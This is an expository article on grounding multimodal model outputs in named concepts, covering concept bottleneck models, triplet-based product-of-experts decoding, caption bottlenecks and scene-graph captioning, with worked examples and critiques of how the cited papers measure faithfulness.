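# Grounding generated text in named concepts in multimodal models: methods and what they guarantee about faithfulness

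## What it means to base generated text on named concepts

Some artificial intelligence models describe images or answer questions about them. Grounding their text in named concepts means building the models so that a person can trace the text to items with ordinary names, such as a pancake, a plate, or the fact that one lies on the other. This work is part of interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies how neural networks reach their outputs. To turn an image into a sentence, a network computes long lists of numbers that no reader can interpret directly. Grounding adds, or tries to find, a stage where the same information is expressed as named concepts. A radiologist could then ask whether a model would still report severe arthritis if the bone spur it listed were not there.

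### From image to text

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and generates text. Most current ones have three parts, as described in the survey *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models* (Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit, 2025). An image encoder divides the picture into small patches and turns each into a vector (a list of numbers). A connector converts these vectors into the format a language model uses for words, and the language model produces the text. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues, 2024) examines a model whose connector compresses the whole image into ten vectors, which are placed before the text as if they were its first ten words. The large trained network that turns the image and question into internal vectors is usually called the backbone.

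The text comes out one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. This is the next-token distribution. For an image x and a question q, the probability of a whole text is the product of the steps:

p(y₁ … yₙ | x, q) = ∏ᵢ p(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, x, q)

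Under the simplest rule, greedy decoding, the program appends the most probable token to the text and repeats. Each token's probability is conditioned on the image x. Any claim that a text is based on concepts means that the probabilities are conditioned on concepts, either instead of the image or in addition to it.

In this literature, a concept is a named item that a person can recognise, such as an object, an attribute or a relation. The concept layer is the stage at which the model represents its information as concepts. It can be a row of numbers, one per concept, or a few short written statements.

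### The plate near the fork

*Relational Bottleneck Models* (Yamaguchi and Nishida, 2026) gives an example of both forms of statement. It uses an image from GQA, a collection of pictures with questions about them, and a question about what type of food is on top of the plate near the fork. The open model Qwen3-VL-8B produced two sets of concepts for it, one when told to list separate concepts and one when told to list relations.

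| Separate concepts | Triplets |
|---|---|
| pancake with butter: 0.7 | (pancake, is located near, fork): 0.95 |
| scramble eggs: 0.6 | (pancake, is on, plate): 0.9 |
| bacon strips: 0.6 | (pancake, has on top, butter): 0.85 |

A triplet is a relation written as subject, predicate and object. The scores are numbers between 0 and 1 that the model generates to rate how much each item matters to the answer. They are not probabilities that the item is in the picture, and Yamaguchi and Nishida treat them only as a rough ranking because scores generated this way are often badly calibrated. In their method, the model then answers from the triplets alone, without the image, using a weighted combination called a product of experts.

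The left-hand column has lost something that no later step can restore. Imagine a second photograph with the same three foods, in which the bacon lies on the plate by the fork and the pancake sits across the table. The names of the foods present are identical. Any procedure that receives only the question and those names has to give both photographs the same answer, so it gets at least one of them wrong, and a more capable language model would not help. The scores could break the tie, but 0.7 against 0.6 tells a reader that the pancake matters more without telling them why. The triplets keep the reason: all three have the pancake as subject, and between them they tie it to the plate and to the fork. (Even here the reader fills a gap. The question can be taken to mean that the plate is near the fork, and no triplet puts it there.)

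A list of separate concepts can include relations if they are part of the names, as in "pancake with butter", but each combination then needs its own name. A hundred objects and twenty predicates would require nearly 200,000 names, whereas triplets of two objects and a predicate can express the same relations with 120 words. A full set of objects, attributes and relations for one image is called a scene graph.

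### The original concept bottleneck model

The modern form of the idea comes from Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, and it had nothing to do with text. Systems from around 2009 had already recognised faces and animals by way of named attributes, but neural networks trained straight from picture to label soon beat them on accuracy. Koh and colleagues returned to the older plan with modern networks. One function, g, maps an image x to k concept values, and a second function, f, maps those values to a label:

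ŷ = f(g(x))

The experiments cover two tasks. In one, the model predicts ten clinical variables from a knee X-ray, such as bone spurs and joint space narrowing, and uses them to assign one of four arthritis grades. In the other, it predicts 112 yes-or-no attributes from a bird photograph, such as wing colour, and uses them to choose one of 200 species. Because f receives only the concept values, the image can affect the output only through the concept layer, which makes the design a strict bottleneck.

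Training needs images that people have annotated with both the concepts and the label. In the joint version, the two functions learn together by minimising

Σᵢ [ ℓ( f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ ) + λ Σⱼ ℓⱼ( gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ ) ]

where ℓ measures the error on the label y of example i, and ℓⱼ the error on its j-th concept c. The number λ sets how much the concepts count. As λ approaches zero, nothing holds the middle values to their names and the model becomes an ordinary network. As λ grows without limit, the model approaches the sequential version, in which g first learns the concepts by themselves and f then learns from whatever g puts out. In a third version, the independent one, f learns from the true annotated concepts and meets g's predictions only at test time.

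Models with the bottleneck were nearly as accurate as standard networks on these tasks, or slightly more so. On the X-rays, the joint model had a root mean square error of 0.418 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.441 for a standard network. On the birds, it misclassified the species 19.9% of the time, compared with 17.5% for the standard network.

Unlike a standard network, the model can be corrected by hand. If a doctor sees that what the model lists as a bone spur is an artefact of the X-ray, she can overwrite that value and let f recompute the grade. Such a deliberate change is called an intervention. Koh and colleagues simulated interventions by replacing predicted concept values with the annotated ones. On the X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because no doctors took part and the simulation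 for the birds assumed experts who never misidentify an attribute.

When Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01 for the X-rays, replacing the model's concept values with the true ones slightly increased the error. The layer's values were still labeled with concept names, but f had learned to use them in some other way. An intervention also changes only the value inside the model, not the knee itself. Swelling may predict arthritis well without causing it, so correcting the "swelling" value can make the predicted grade more accurate even if reducing the swelling would not change the arthritis.

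### What had to change for text

*The Illusion of Control* (2026) briefly traces how researchers extended the bottleneck from images to text classification and then to text generation. The move to generation changes f most, because a classifier chooses once from a fixed set of labels, while a text generator chooses from the whole vocabulary at every token, and each choice depends on the tokens before it. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) added a concept layer and a linear prediction layer to pretrained language models, and they had to design separate training procedures for classification and generation.

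The set of concepts also changes, because a list of 112 attributes can be enough for birds but not for everything a sentence might be about. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built a library of more than 33,000 concepts for a text-only model, but they still added an unnamed part for whatever the named concepts miss, as earlier generative bottlenecks did. Those earlier models are trained with a penalty that pushes the unnamed part to carry different information from the named part. In a model that takes images, an unnamed part like this would be a side channel, meaning any route by which image information reaches the output without passing through the concept layer. Yamaguchi and Nishida instead drop the fixed list. Their model writes up to five new triplets for each question, with no concept annotations or extra training, so the same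 network serves as g while it has the image and as f once it does not.

The f of a bird classifier holds only what it learned about attributes and species, but a language model also has a great deal of general knowledge, whatever concepts it is given. That knowledge includes the fact that pancakes tend to come with syrup, so given (pancake, is on, plate), the model may well add the syrup. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit cite research that attributes hallucination, the description of things not in the picture, to too much reliance on such expectations, with the influence of the image fading as the text gets longer. A strict bottleneck keeps unlisted image information out of the text but doesn't prevent the model from inventing details.

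### Two meanings of grounding

Chandu, Bisk and Black (2021) found in *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP* that language researchers use "grounding" for any linking of text to data or to something other than text, while cognitive scientists use it for the process by which two speakers establish what they both know. Work on images uses the word in two narrower senses that are easy to confuse.

Grounding can mean tying a word to a region of the image or to a concept inside the model. In a typical test of the first kind, described in *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), the model receives a phrase such as "giraffe with lowered head" and must draw a box around that giraffe. The answer usually counts as correct if the overlap between the model's box and the true box is more than half of the total area they cover. The triplet (pancake, is on, plate) is an example of the second kind, and it contains no coordinates.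 Parekh and colleagues use the word in a related way. They find directions in a model's internal vectors and "ground" each one by attaching the words it decodes to and the images that activate it most. This names the direction but does not locate anything in a new image.

A model can name a concept correctly but locate it in the wrong part of the image. In *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026) show a concept model that correctly reports the inner side of a lampshade in one picture and a cat's leg in another, but the image evidence for these reports peaks on the lamp's stem and on the background. The lamp error probably occurs because shades and stems often appear together. Training a model to locate objects does not guarantee accurate text either. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit note a study that found no causal link between such training and fewer invented objects in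 models' answers and captions.

### Faithful, plausible, accurate

A model's rationale is the set of concepts, triplets or sentences that it gives as the basis of its output. People praise rationales for three different qualities: faithfulness, plausibility and accuracy. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes the first two. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the output, and plausibility is how convincing it is to people. Accuracy is whether the rationale is true of the image.

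A rationale can easily be accurate about the image but unfaithful to the model, or the reverse. Suppose the model answers "pancake" to the breakfast question only because most questions about breakfast plates in its training data had that answer. It then prints (pancake, is on, plate). The triplet is accurate, and any reader would accept it, but it is unfaithful because the model would have answered "pancake" even if the plate had held bacon. Suppose instead that a strict bottleneck misreads the photograph, writes (waffle, is on, plate) and produces "waffle" from that statement. This rationale is false of the image but faithful to the model, so it is more useful than the first for finding out what went wrong.

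Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this distinction that people's ratings of explanations cannot measure faithfulness, because raters don't know how the model works. If they did, they would not need the explanation. They also argue that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" should be tested like any other. They prefer to measure faithfulness by degree, because almost every method would fail a yes-or-no test.

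Much of the literature uses the words differently, so a score labelled "faithfulness" may measure accuracy instead. Yamaguchi and Nishida's faithfulness score does, because it comes from another AI model, GPT-5-mini, which is instructed to judge whether the rationale makes accurate claims about the scene. They test dependence separately, by swapping rationales. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) call a concept predictor faithful when it recovers the true concepts, which is also a measure of accuracy, but of the concept layer. Their work also shows why right answers are poor evidence about concepts. When they filled the layer with meaningless random combinations of the backbone's values, the classifier on top could still reach competitive accuracy. With enough random combinations, the layer preserves most of what the backbone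 computed, and the classifier can recover it.

### Four questions to ask of an explanation

To test whether the text depends on the concepts, one can replace (pancake, is on, plate) with (waffle, is on, plate), keep everything else the same, and check whether the answer changes. If the model still has the image as input when it answers, the image may outweigh the edit.

Whether the concepts are true of the image is a separate test, which requires comparing them with the photograph, without considering the model's answer. The misread waffle fails this test, even though the model's answer depends on the concepts.

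Showing that the concepts account for the model's own answer is harder. Editing a concept can change the answer even when most of the answer's content comes from a side channel or from leakage, which is information that a concept's value carries beyond what its name describes. The concepts also have to account for wrong answers. If the model wrongly outputs "bacon", the explanation should give the reasons it did so, but a generator that has learned to imitate human explanations may give convincing reasons that played no part in the answer.

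*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) states the assumption behind writing text from concepts, which is that once the concepts are known, the image adds no further information about the text. The paper's decomposition of text through concepts holds strictly only if the concepts cover everything relevant and do not overlap, so the paper adopts it as an approximation. A list containing both "pancake with butter" and "butter" would overlap. The breakfast list does not overlap, but it is incomplete. Neither it nor the triplets include the colour of the plate, which matters only if someone asks about it.

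## The case for writing the text from the concepts alone

A short list of concepts will always leave something out, as the breakfast triplets leave out the colour of the plate. Supporters of a strict bottleneck accept this and give the generator only the concepts and the question, without the image. Anything the text contains about this particular photograph must then have come through the concepts, because nothing else connects the two. The model therefore satisfies the assumption that the image adds nothing beyond the concepts, even though that assumption may be false of photographs.

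### The argument

Let x be the image, q the question, c the contents of the concept layer and y the text. A strict bottleneck is the chain

x → c → y

with the question available at both steps. If the model can produce different concepts on different runs, the probability of a text is a sum over all the concepts it might have produced:

p(y | x, q) = Σ_c p(c | x, q) · p(y | c, q)

The second factor doesn't contain x. Each token of the text also depends on the tokens before it, but those were generated from c and q alone, so the whole text is too, whatever its length. By the data processing inequality, the text cannot carry more information about the image than the concepts do.

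None of this depends on the model's size or accuracy, and an engineer can check it by reading the program, without running an experiment. But the second step must start afresh from the written concepts. Language models usually save time by storing the vectors they have computed for earlier tokens. If the model computed its vectors for the triplets while the image was part of the input, those vectors already contain information about the image, and reusing them would let that information reach the text without passing through the written concepts.

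A reader can use this argument to work out where a detail came from. Suppose the model answers the breakfast question with "a pancake on a blue plate". No triplet mentions a colour, so "blue" came from the language model's general associations with plates, even if the plate happens to be blue. If the image had still been among the inputs, the model might have correctly picked up "blue" from it, and the reader could not tell from the triplets which source it came from.

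Koh and colleagues supported their bottleneck by comparing it with two other network designs. The first predicts the concepts and the label from the same image, with no connection from the concepts to the label, so overwriting a concept doesn't affect the label. The second feeds both the image and the predicted concepts into the last stage. Overwriting a concept can then change the label, but nobody can change that concept in isolation because the last stage still receives information about it from the image.

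Most vision-language models that write out their reasoning have this last kind of wiring. In multimodal chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes a rationale and then answers from the image, the rationale and the question together. Yamaguchi, Nishida and Chijiwa (2025), in *Rationale-Enhanced Decoding for Multi-modal Chain-of-Thought*, measured how much each group of input tokens contributed to the output in a middle layer of the model Gemma-3-12B. The rationale contributed heavily when the model had only the rationale and the question, but the image dominated once both were present. (Giving the model a rationale written for a different image hardly changed its accuracy either.) Their remedy was to compute one next-token distribution from the image and another from the rationale r, and multiply them:

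p̂(y) ∝ p(y | x, q) · p(y | r, q)^λ

The number λ sets the rationale's weight. For any two tokens, the final odds are the odds given the rationale, raised to the power λ, times the odds given the image, so a strong enough preference from the image can still outweigh the rationale. Yamaguchi and Nishida gave this as their reason for going further and removing the image.

A strict bottleneck guarantees only part of faithfulness, which Madsen and colleagues divide into five conditions. The three causal conditions are that the variables in the explanation take part in computing the output, that the explanation correctly predicts the effect of changing a variable, and that the changes are of a kind that training prepared the model for. The two semantic conditions are that each variable's description is accurate and that the variables together account for at least a stated share of the output.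 A strict bottleneck meets the first causal condition automatically. If its last step is a plain sum, it also meets the second, because anyone can calculate the effect of a change in advance, but it still cannot make the descriptions accurate.

### A program run over named objects

*The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (Mao, Gan and colleagues, 2019) describes an early system of this kind for answering questions about images. A detector finds the objects in the picture, and a second network turns each object into a vector that combines features of the object's region with features of the whole image. The whole-image features help the system judge relative properties such as size and position.

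For each attribute, such as colour or shape, the system has a small learned network that maps an object's vector into a space for that attribute alone. The concepts are vectors in the same space, so "cube", "sphere" and "cylinder" each have a learned position in the shape space. To decide whether object i is a cube, the system computes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is larger the more nearly they point the same way:

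P(object i is a cube) = σ( (cos(Shape(oᵢ), v_cube) − γ) / τ )

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant γ is the similarity at which the probability reaches one half, and τ controls how sharply the probability rises around that point. For a relation such as "left of", the system joins the vectors of each pair of objects and compares the result with a vector for the relation.

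A separate network translates the question into a program without using the image. The programs consist of thirteen possible operations. For "What is the colour of the cube right of the red matte object?" the program is

Query(Colour, Filter(Cube, Relate(Right, Filter(Red matte, Scene))))

and it runs from the inside out. Scene gives every object the value 1. The inner Filter lowers each value to the probability that the object is red and matte, if that is smaller. Relate then gives each object the probability that it lies to the right of the selected one. Suppose a green cube and a blue sphere both do, with values of 0.95 and 0.90. The outer Filter leaves the cube near 0.95 and cuts the sphere to its probability of being a cube, perhaps 0.02, so Query takes the colour almost entirely from the cube and returns "green".

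A person can inspect the values after every operation. The operations are fixed arithmetic with nothing learned in them, so unlike a language model that writes from triplets, they aren't influenced by what colour cubes usually are. One small gap in the naming is that the system decides whether two objects have the same colour by comparing their vectors in the colour space directly, without assigning either object a named colour.

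Mao and colleagues trained the system on images with questions and answers, without labels for the concepts or examples of correct programs. The object detector, however, needed images with boxes around the objects. They had to start with short questions about scenes of at most three objects, because otherwise recognition was no better than guessing. A wrong program can give the right answer by luck. If the same red object stands to the left of both a sphere and a cube, a program that confuses the sphere with the cube still finds it. But such programs fail on other scenes, and the trained system recovered the intended program for more than 99.9% of questions.

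The tests used CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes of coloured solids. With a tenth of the training images, the system answered 98.9% of questions correctly, while two networks that reason by attention over image features scored 54.2% and 67.3%. On real photographs, it did only about as well as ordinary baselines. It can also answer only with a concept it has learned, a number, or yes or no. Writing a sentence requires mapping concepts to a whole vocabulary.

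### From concept units to words

Sun and colleagues built that connection in models that read and write only text. Their text classifier is a strict bottleneck, in which a linear layer receives only the values of named concepts. Each concept's contribution to a class's score is its value times a weight, so removing a concept has a predictable effect. When they removed "overpriced" from a model that rates reviews as positive or negative, the ratings of 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. According to a separate language model, 79% of those reviews did complain about the price.

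The version that generates text has two groups of units between the language model's last internal vector and its vocabulary. One group has names and the other doesn't. The score of each token v, called its logit, is a weighted sum over both:

logit(v) = Σⱼ W_vj aⱼ + Σₘ V_vm uₘ

Here aⱼ is the value of named concept j and uₘ the value of unnamed unit m. Sun and colleagues set negative concept values to zero because a negative value could mean either the concept's absence or its opposite. A penalty during training also keeps most of the weights from concepts to tokens at or near zero.

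In the experiments, the concepts were each dataset's categories, which for news were world, sport, business and technology. Four numbers don't contain enough information for a news story, so the unnamed units have to carry everything else, including the grammar and the people involved. They can also carry the topic, in which case the last layer may rely on them and make little use of the named units. To prevent this, Sun and colleagues trained a small linear classifier to predict the topic from the unnamed units, while training those units to make its predictions uninformative. This can remove only topic information that a linear classifier can detect.

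They then set one concept to 100 and the others to 0, generated 100 tokens without a prompt, and used a separate classifier to identify the topic of the result. The news text matched the chosen topic 85% of the time, against 52% for a model trained without the extra classifier. For encyclopedia topics in 14 categories, the figures were 76% and 21%. The named units recognised the topic of existing text equally well in both models, with about 94% accuracy for news and 99% for the encyclopedia topics. A unit can evidently recognise its concept almost perfectly even when the model makes little use of that unit in writing.

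The text-only model that Madsen and colleagues built also has a sum before the vocabulary. They write the language model's last internal vector h as

h = k̂ + û + ε

where k̂ is a weighted sum of vectors for the named concepts, û is the same for a much larger number of unnamed ones, and ε is whatever remains. Each token's logit then splits exactly into contributions from the three parts. But since ε is defined as the remainder, the parts add up to the same vector the model would have used without them. The split accounts for the information without restricting it, although randomly dropping ε during training does teach the model to rely on it less. For a strict bottleneck, both û and ε would have to go.

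### Writing from triplets

Yamaguchi and Nishida's method doesn't need an unnamed part because its concept layer is written language, with new triplets for each image and question.

In the first stage, the model receives the image and the question, along with an instruction to identify the visual relations that matter for the answer. It writes up to five of them in JSON, a standard text format for structured data. Each entry holds one triplet and its importance score between 0 and 1. The program then discards the image and turns the scores s₁ … s_K into weights with softmax:

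wₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

For the second stage, the program makes a separate input for each triplet, consisting of the question, that one triplet and whatever text the model has written so far. The same language model produces a next-token distribution for each input. The program raises each distribution to the power of its weight and multiplies them together:

p̂(y) ∝ ∏ₖ p(y | rₖ, q)^wₖ

This gives the same result as a weighted sum of the logits, which is how Yamaguchi and Nishida implement it. The program appends the most probable token to the answer and to every input, then repeats until the answer is complete.

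The three triplets for the breakfast photograph have scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85. Their exponentials are 2.586, 2.460 and 2.340, which sum to 7.385. Dividing each one by that sum gives the weights in the table. The probabilities in the last two columns are invented, and for simplicity the vocabulary has only two tokens.

| Triplet | Score | Weight | "pancake" | "butter" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (pancake, is located near, fork) | 0.95 | 0.350 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
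| (pancake, is on, plate) | 0.90 | 0.333 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| (pancake, has on top, butter) | 0.85 | 0.317 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

For "pancake", the product is 0.9^0.350 × 0.8^0.333 × 0.4^0.317, or about 0.67. For "butter", it is about 0.22. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, so the model writes "pancake", even though the third triplet alone would have led to "butter".

Because the probabilities are multiplied, a token is unlikely to be chosen if any triplet gives it a very low probability. If the third triplet gave "pancake" a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.4, the final probability of "pancake" would fall to 0.28 and the model would write "butter", even though the other two triplets favor "pancake". A weighted average of the probabilities would have kept "pancake" at 0.58. Yamaguchi and Nishida compare the product to a logical AND. They suggest this is why raising the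 limit from about five triplets to ten did not improve the answers, since a longer list is more likely to include a bad triplet.

### Do the importance scores matter?

A weight of 0.350 is hardly different from one of 0.317. The scores can differ by at most 1, so under this formula no triplet's weight can be more than about 2.7 times another's. If the model gave one triplet a score of 0 and four others a score of 1, the first would still have a weight of 0.08.

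Yamaguchi and Nishida tested the parts of their method by changing one at a time, using Qwen3-VL-8B and 100 questions from GQA.

| Version | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| All triplets read at once, without the product | 59.0% |
| Full method | 53.0% |
| Separate concepts in place of triplets | 49.0% |
| Importance weights shuffled among the triplets | 46.0% |
| Uniform weights | 38.0% |

They conclude from the last two rows that the self-reported scores are essential, but the bottom row is hard to explain. "Uniform" means that every weight is 1, so the weights no longer sum to one. This makes no difference under greedy decoding, which they used throughout. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number multiplies every token's combined logit by that number, so the largest stays the largest. In the breakfast example, the program picks "pancake" over "butter" in both cases, although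 weights of one third favour it by 2.9 to 1 and weights of 1 by 24 to 1.

The fall from 53% to 38% must therefore come from the difference between equal weights and the self-reported ones. For the breakfast triplets, that difference is less than 0.02 per weight, which can change the chosen token only when two tokens are almost tied. Scores for other questions may be further apart, and GQA counts an answer as correct only if it matches exactly, so a small change in wording can make an answer count as wrong. Even so, a loss of 15 answers in 100 is more than the equations suggest. If the exact scores were so important, shuffling them should lower accuracy at least as much as ignoring them, but it lowered accuracy less. With only 100 questions, each percentage has a standard error of about five points, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

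The top row matters more to the case for strict bottlenecks. In that version, the model reads the question and all the triplets together, then answers. It still has no image, so the argument from the chain applies equally, and it got six more questions right. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on the product. The product adds a breakdown by triplet, because each token's combined logit is a sum with one term per triplet. Yamaguchi and Nishida defend it for this reason, saying that without it each triplet's contribution would not be tied to its score.

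The drawback of the breakdown is that each pass through the model uses only one triplet. Suppose the question is whether the food with butter on it is on a plate. Answering it takes two triplets, one for the butter on top of the pancake and one for the pancake on the plate. A model can combine them if it reads both in one pass, but if it reads them in separate passes, it can only make a separate guess from each. This may be why reading the triplets together gave more correct answers, although a difference of six questions is too small to be sure.

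In the same test, the "faithfulness" rating from the GPT-5-mini judge fell from 3.52 to 3.05 out of 5 when the model read all the triplets at once. Yamaguchi and Nishida take this as a sign that the product improves the explanations. But that rating is supposed to measure whether the triplets describe the scene accurately, and the change affected only how the model used them afterwards. The judge's other two ratings did not change. The judge also sees the model's answer, so a different answer may have influenced how it rated the same triplets. The better evidence that the text depends on the triplets is that the model had no other access to the image.

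### A caption as the concept layer

The concept layer can also be ordinary prose. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model describes an image, and a second model uses only that description to assign a label, such as the species of a bird. Text is the bottleneck here, whereas it is the output in a system that writes from concepts. The same argument still applies, because the image can affect the label only through the words of the caption.

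For most of their datasets, Cagliyan and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-2B write five captions per image. In the prompt, they gave the model a checklist of attributes such as colour, texture, parts and spatial arrangement, and discouraged it from naming the category. They varied the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, so that the captions would differ.

If a caption named the species, the second step would be trivial, so a program searches each caption for the names of the classes and of broader groups and replaces them with a neutral phrase such as "the object". Cagliyan and colleagues then trained RoBERTa, a language model that reads text but not images, to predict the label from one censored caption at a time. For a new image, it computes the logits of all the labels for each caption and averages them across captions. This is the same calculation as a product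 of experts with equal weights, but each caption describes the whole image, so the model gets more information in a single pass than it would from one triplet.

Cagliyan and colleagues call the design free of leakage by construction, for two reasons. The classifier receives only words, which leave less room for hidden information than exact decimal values. The captioning model is also frozen while the classifier learns, so training cannot make its captions carry hidden signals that help the classifier. Koh and colleagues' independent bottleneck had a similar separation. But censoring removes only the species names, and a captioning model that has recognised the species might still describe it in characteristic phrases.

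A caption has many words, and the classifier doesn't depend on all of them equally. To find the important phrases, Cagliyan and colleagues first use the gradient, which measures how sensitive the label's logit is to small changes in each word's vector, to pick out candidates. They then delete each candidate phrase w from the caption t and record how far the logit z of the correct label y falls:

Δ(w) = max(0, z_y(t) − z_y(t without w))

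The procedure groups phrases with similar meanings and adds up their scores to get the importance of each concept for a class. This produces a list of concepts for each species that nobody had to write in advance. The list includes only concepts that supported correct answers, because the procedure uses only training images that the classifier labelled correctly and counts a phrase as zero if it lowered the correct label's logit. To find out why the classifier mistook one bird for another, someone would have to delete phrases from that bird's own captions and see which ones had favoured the wrong label.

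## The case for letting concepts guide a generator that still sees the image

If someone asks what colour the plate is, a model that has only the three breakfast triplets must guess, although the photograph shows the answer. Adding colours to the concept layer would let the model answer that question but not, for example, one about the pattern on the rim. Supporters of a looser design therefore give the generator both the image and the concepts.

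*Explanation Bottleneck Models* (Yamaguchi and Nishida, 2024) explains why a longer list of concepts is only a partial remedy. Most concepts are rare, so a network sees too few examples to learn them, and people have trouble reading explanations with many entries. Developers therefore trim their lists, which leaves gaps in coverage again.

In the looser design, the probability of a text becomes

p(y | x, q) = Σ_c p(c | x, q) · p(y | x, c, q)

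and the second factor now contains the image x. A generator with both inputs could always ignore the image and do whatever a strict bottleneck does, so the best accuracy it could reach is at least as high. (A particular trained model may fall short of that.)

The program computes the concepts from the image, so they contain no information about the scene that the image lacks. They can help only by making that information easier to use or by adding knowledge from elsewhere. *CONCAP* (Ibrahim, Ramos and Kementchedjhieva, 2025) tests concepts in a model that writes captions in 36 languages. For each image, a separate image-text model picks the ten closest words from a list in the target language, and the program puts them in the prompt after the words "This image might contain". The generator also receives the image features and some captions of similar pictures. Adding the concept words raised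 the average CIDEr score from 31.4 to 34.2. CIDEr measures how many short word sequences a caption shares with captions that people wrote for the same image. The words probably help by supplying vocabulary in languages the generator knows less well, but the generator can still write a caption that uses none of them.

### Scene-graph captioning

*Auto-Encoding Scene Graphs for Image Captioning* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2018) introduced an influential early design of this kind. Captioning networks of the time tended to produce bland sentences such as "there is a dog on the floor", and older systems that filled in templates from detected objects performed even worse. Yang and colleagues wanted to combine the two approaches.

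Their system first builds a scene graph, using one network to find the objects, a second to classify their attributes and a third to classify the relations between them. The vocabulary is small (305 objects, 103 attributes and 64 relations) because they kept only names that appeared more than 2,000 times in the training annotations.

Each name has a learned vector, and small networks mix the vectors of neighbouring nodes. The new vector for a relation depends on its subject and object, so "with" can mean "holding" in (hand, with, cup) and "wearing" in (head, with, hat). For an object, one network processes the triplets where it is the subject and another processes those where it is the object, and the new vector is the average over all of these triplets.

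The next step is a "dictionary", which is a set of 10,000 learned vectors d₁ … d_K without names. The system replaces each node's vector z with a weighted sum of dictionary entries:

ẑ = Σₖ αₖ dₖ, where α = softmax(Dᵀz)

The columns of the matrix D are the entries, so the entries most similar to z get the most weight. Yang and colleagues trained the dictionary on sentences without images. A parser turned each human caption into a scene graph, and the network used the dictionary to rebuild the caption from the graph. Through this training, the entries come to encode how people usually describe things. For instance, the vector for a yellow, dotted banana moves closer to "ripe banana".

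Visual features enter the captioning system in two places. A node for a detected object combines the vector e of its label with the visual features v of its region:

u = ReLU(W₁e + W₂v) − (W₁e − W₂v)²

W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. A node labelled "banana" therefore also carries information about how this banana looks, even if no attribute in the graph describes its appearance. The decoder, which writes the sentence, receives two versions of the nodes, one from before the dictionary and one from after it. Yang and colleagues added the visual features to make up for what the detectors miss.

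They measured the contribution of each part on a standard set of 5,000 test photographs.

| Version | CIDEr-D |
|---|---|
| Image features only | 120.6 |
| With the image's scene graph | 123.4 |
| With the dictionary but no scene graph of the image | 125.7 |
| With both | 127.8 |

The dictionary alone added 5.1 points, compared with 2.8 for the graph, so more of the gain came from learning how people phrase captions than from naming what is in the picture. Yang and colleagues approvingly note that their system infers rain from an umbrella and a forest from trees. These inferences make captions livelier, but people also carry umbrellas in the sun, and, as with the blue plate, a reader can't tell whether the rain came from the image or from a guess.

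### Explanation Bottleneck Models

In 2024, Yamaguchi and Nishida proposed a system that replaces the fixed list with a sentence. It classifies images, for example by species of bird. An encoder h turns the image into vectors, a text decoder writes an explanation ê from them, and a classifier f chooses the label. The encoder and decoder start from a pretrained captioning model such as BLIP.

Training has to make the explanations useful to the classifier while keeping them readable. Choosing a single word at each step blocks the usual training signal, so training uses a soft approximation called Gumbel-softmax. Classification errors can then change how the decoder writes. In one example, the explanations gradually came to mention the yellow beak of a California gull. To keep the sentences readable, a frozen copy of the original captioning model writes a reference caption for each image, and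 a penalty grows as the decoder makes that caption less probable. Without the penalty, the explanations turned into gibberish, and accuracy on birds was 61.9% instead of 81.0%.

Cagliyan and colleagues, whose own classifier reads only captions, object that image features are present at every stage of this system. The 2024 paper confirms it. Its default classifier is

ŷ = f(h(x), ê)

and takes in the image vectors through cross-attention, a mechanism that lets the processing of each word draw on the image. Yamaguchi and Nishida did this deliberately, following earlier hybrid models that used the image to fill in missing concepts. The explanation is therefore not a bottleneck in Koh and colleagues' sense. The wiring matches the design they built for comparison, in which the last stage receives both the image and the concepts.

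Yamaguchi and Nishida also tested a version whose classifier receives only the text. Their results on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images, show how much the image input contributed.

| Captioning model | Text only | Text and image |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 18.3% | 67.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (LLaMA-2) | 71.4% | 73.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 (Vicuna) | 73.7% | 74.4% |

BLIP's explanations alone were far from enough to support the labels. With the larger LLaVA models, removing the image lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, so keeping it as a side channel meant losing the guarantee for very little gain in accuracy. The LLaVA models may have done well without the image partly because some explanations simply name the class, which Cagliyan and colleagues' censoring was meant to prevent.

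Another test used the default BLIP version on birds. Replacing every explanation with random tokens reduced accuracy from 81.0% to 44.4%, and Yamaguchi and Nishida conclude that the prediction largely depends on the explanation. But 44.4% is far above chance for 200 species, and that accuracy must have come entirely from the image. The drop is also an unreliable measure of the text's contribution, because the classifier wasn't trained on random tokens and they may have disrupted its use of the image too.

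### Writing a scene graph before answering

Large vision-language models made it possible to get a scene graph without training a detector. *Compositional Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Large Multimodal Models* (Mitra, Huang and colleagues, 2023) uses two prompts. The first contains the image, the question and an instruction to list the relevant objects, attributes and relationships in JSON. Including the question limits irrelevant items in the graph. The second prompt contains the image, the graph, the question and an instruction to use both the image and the graph.

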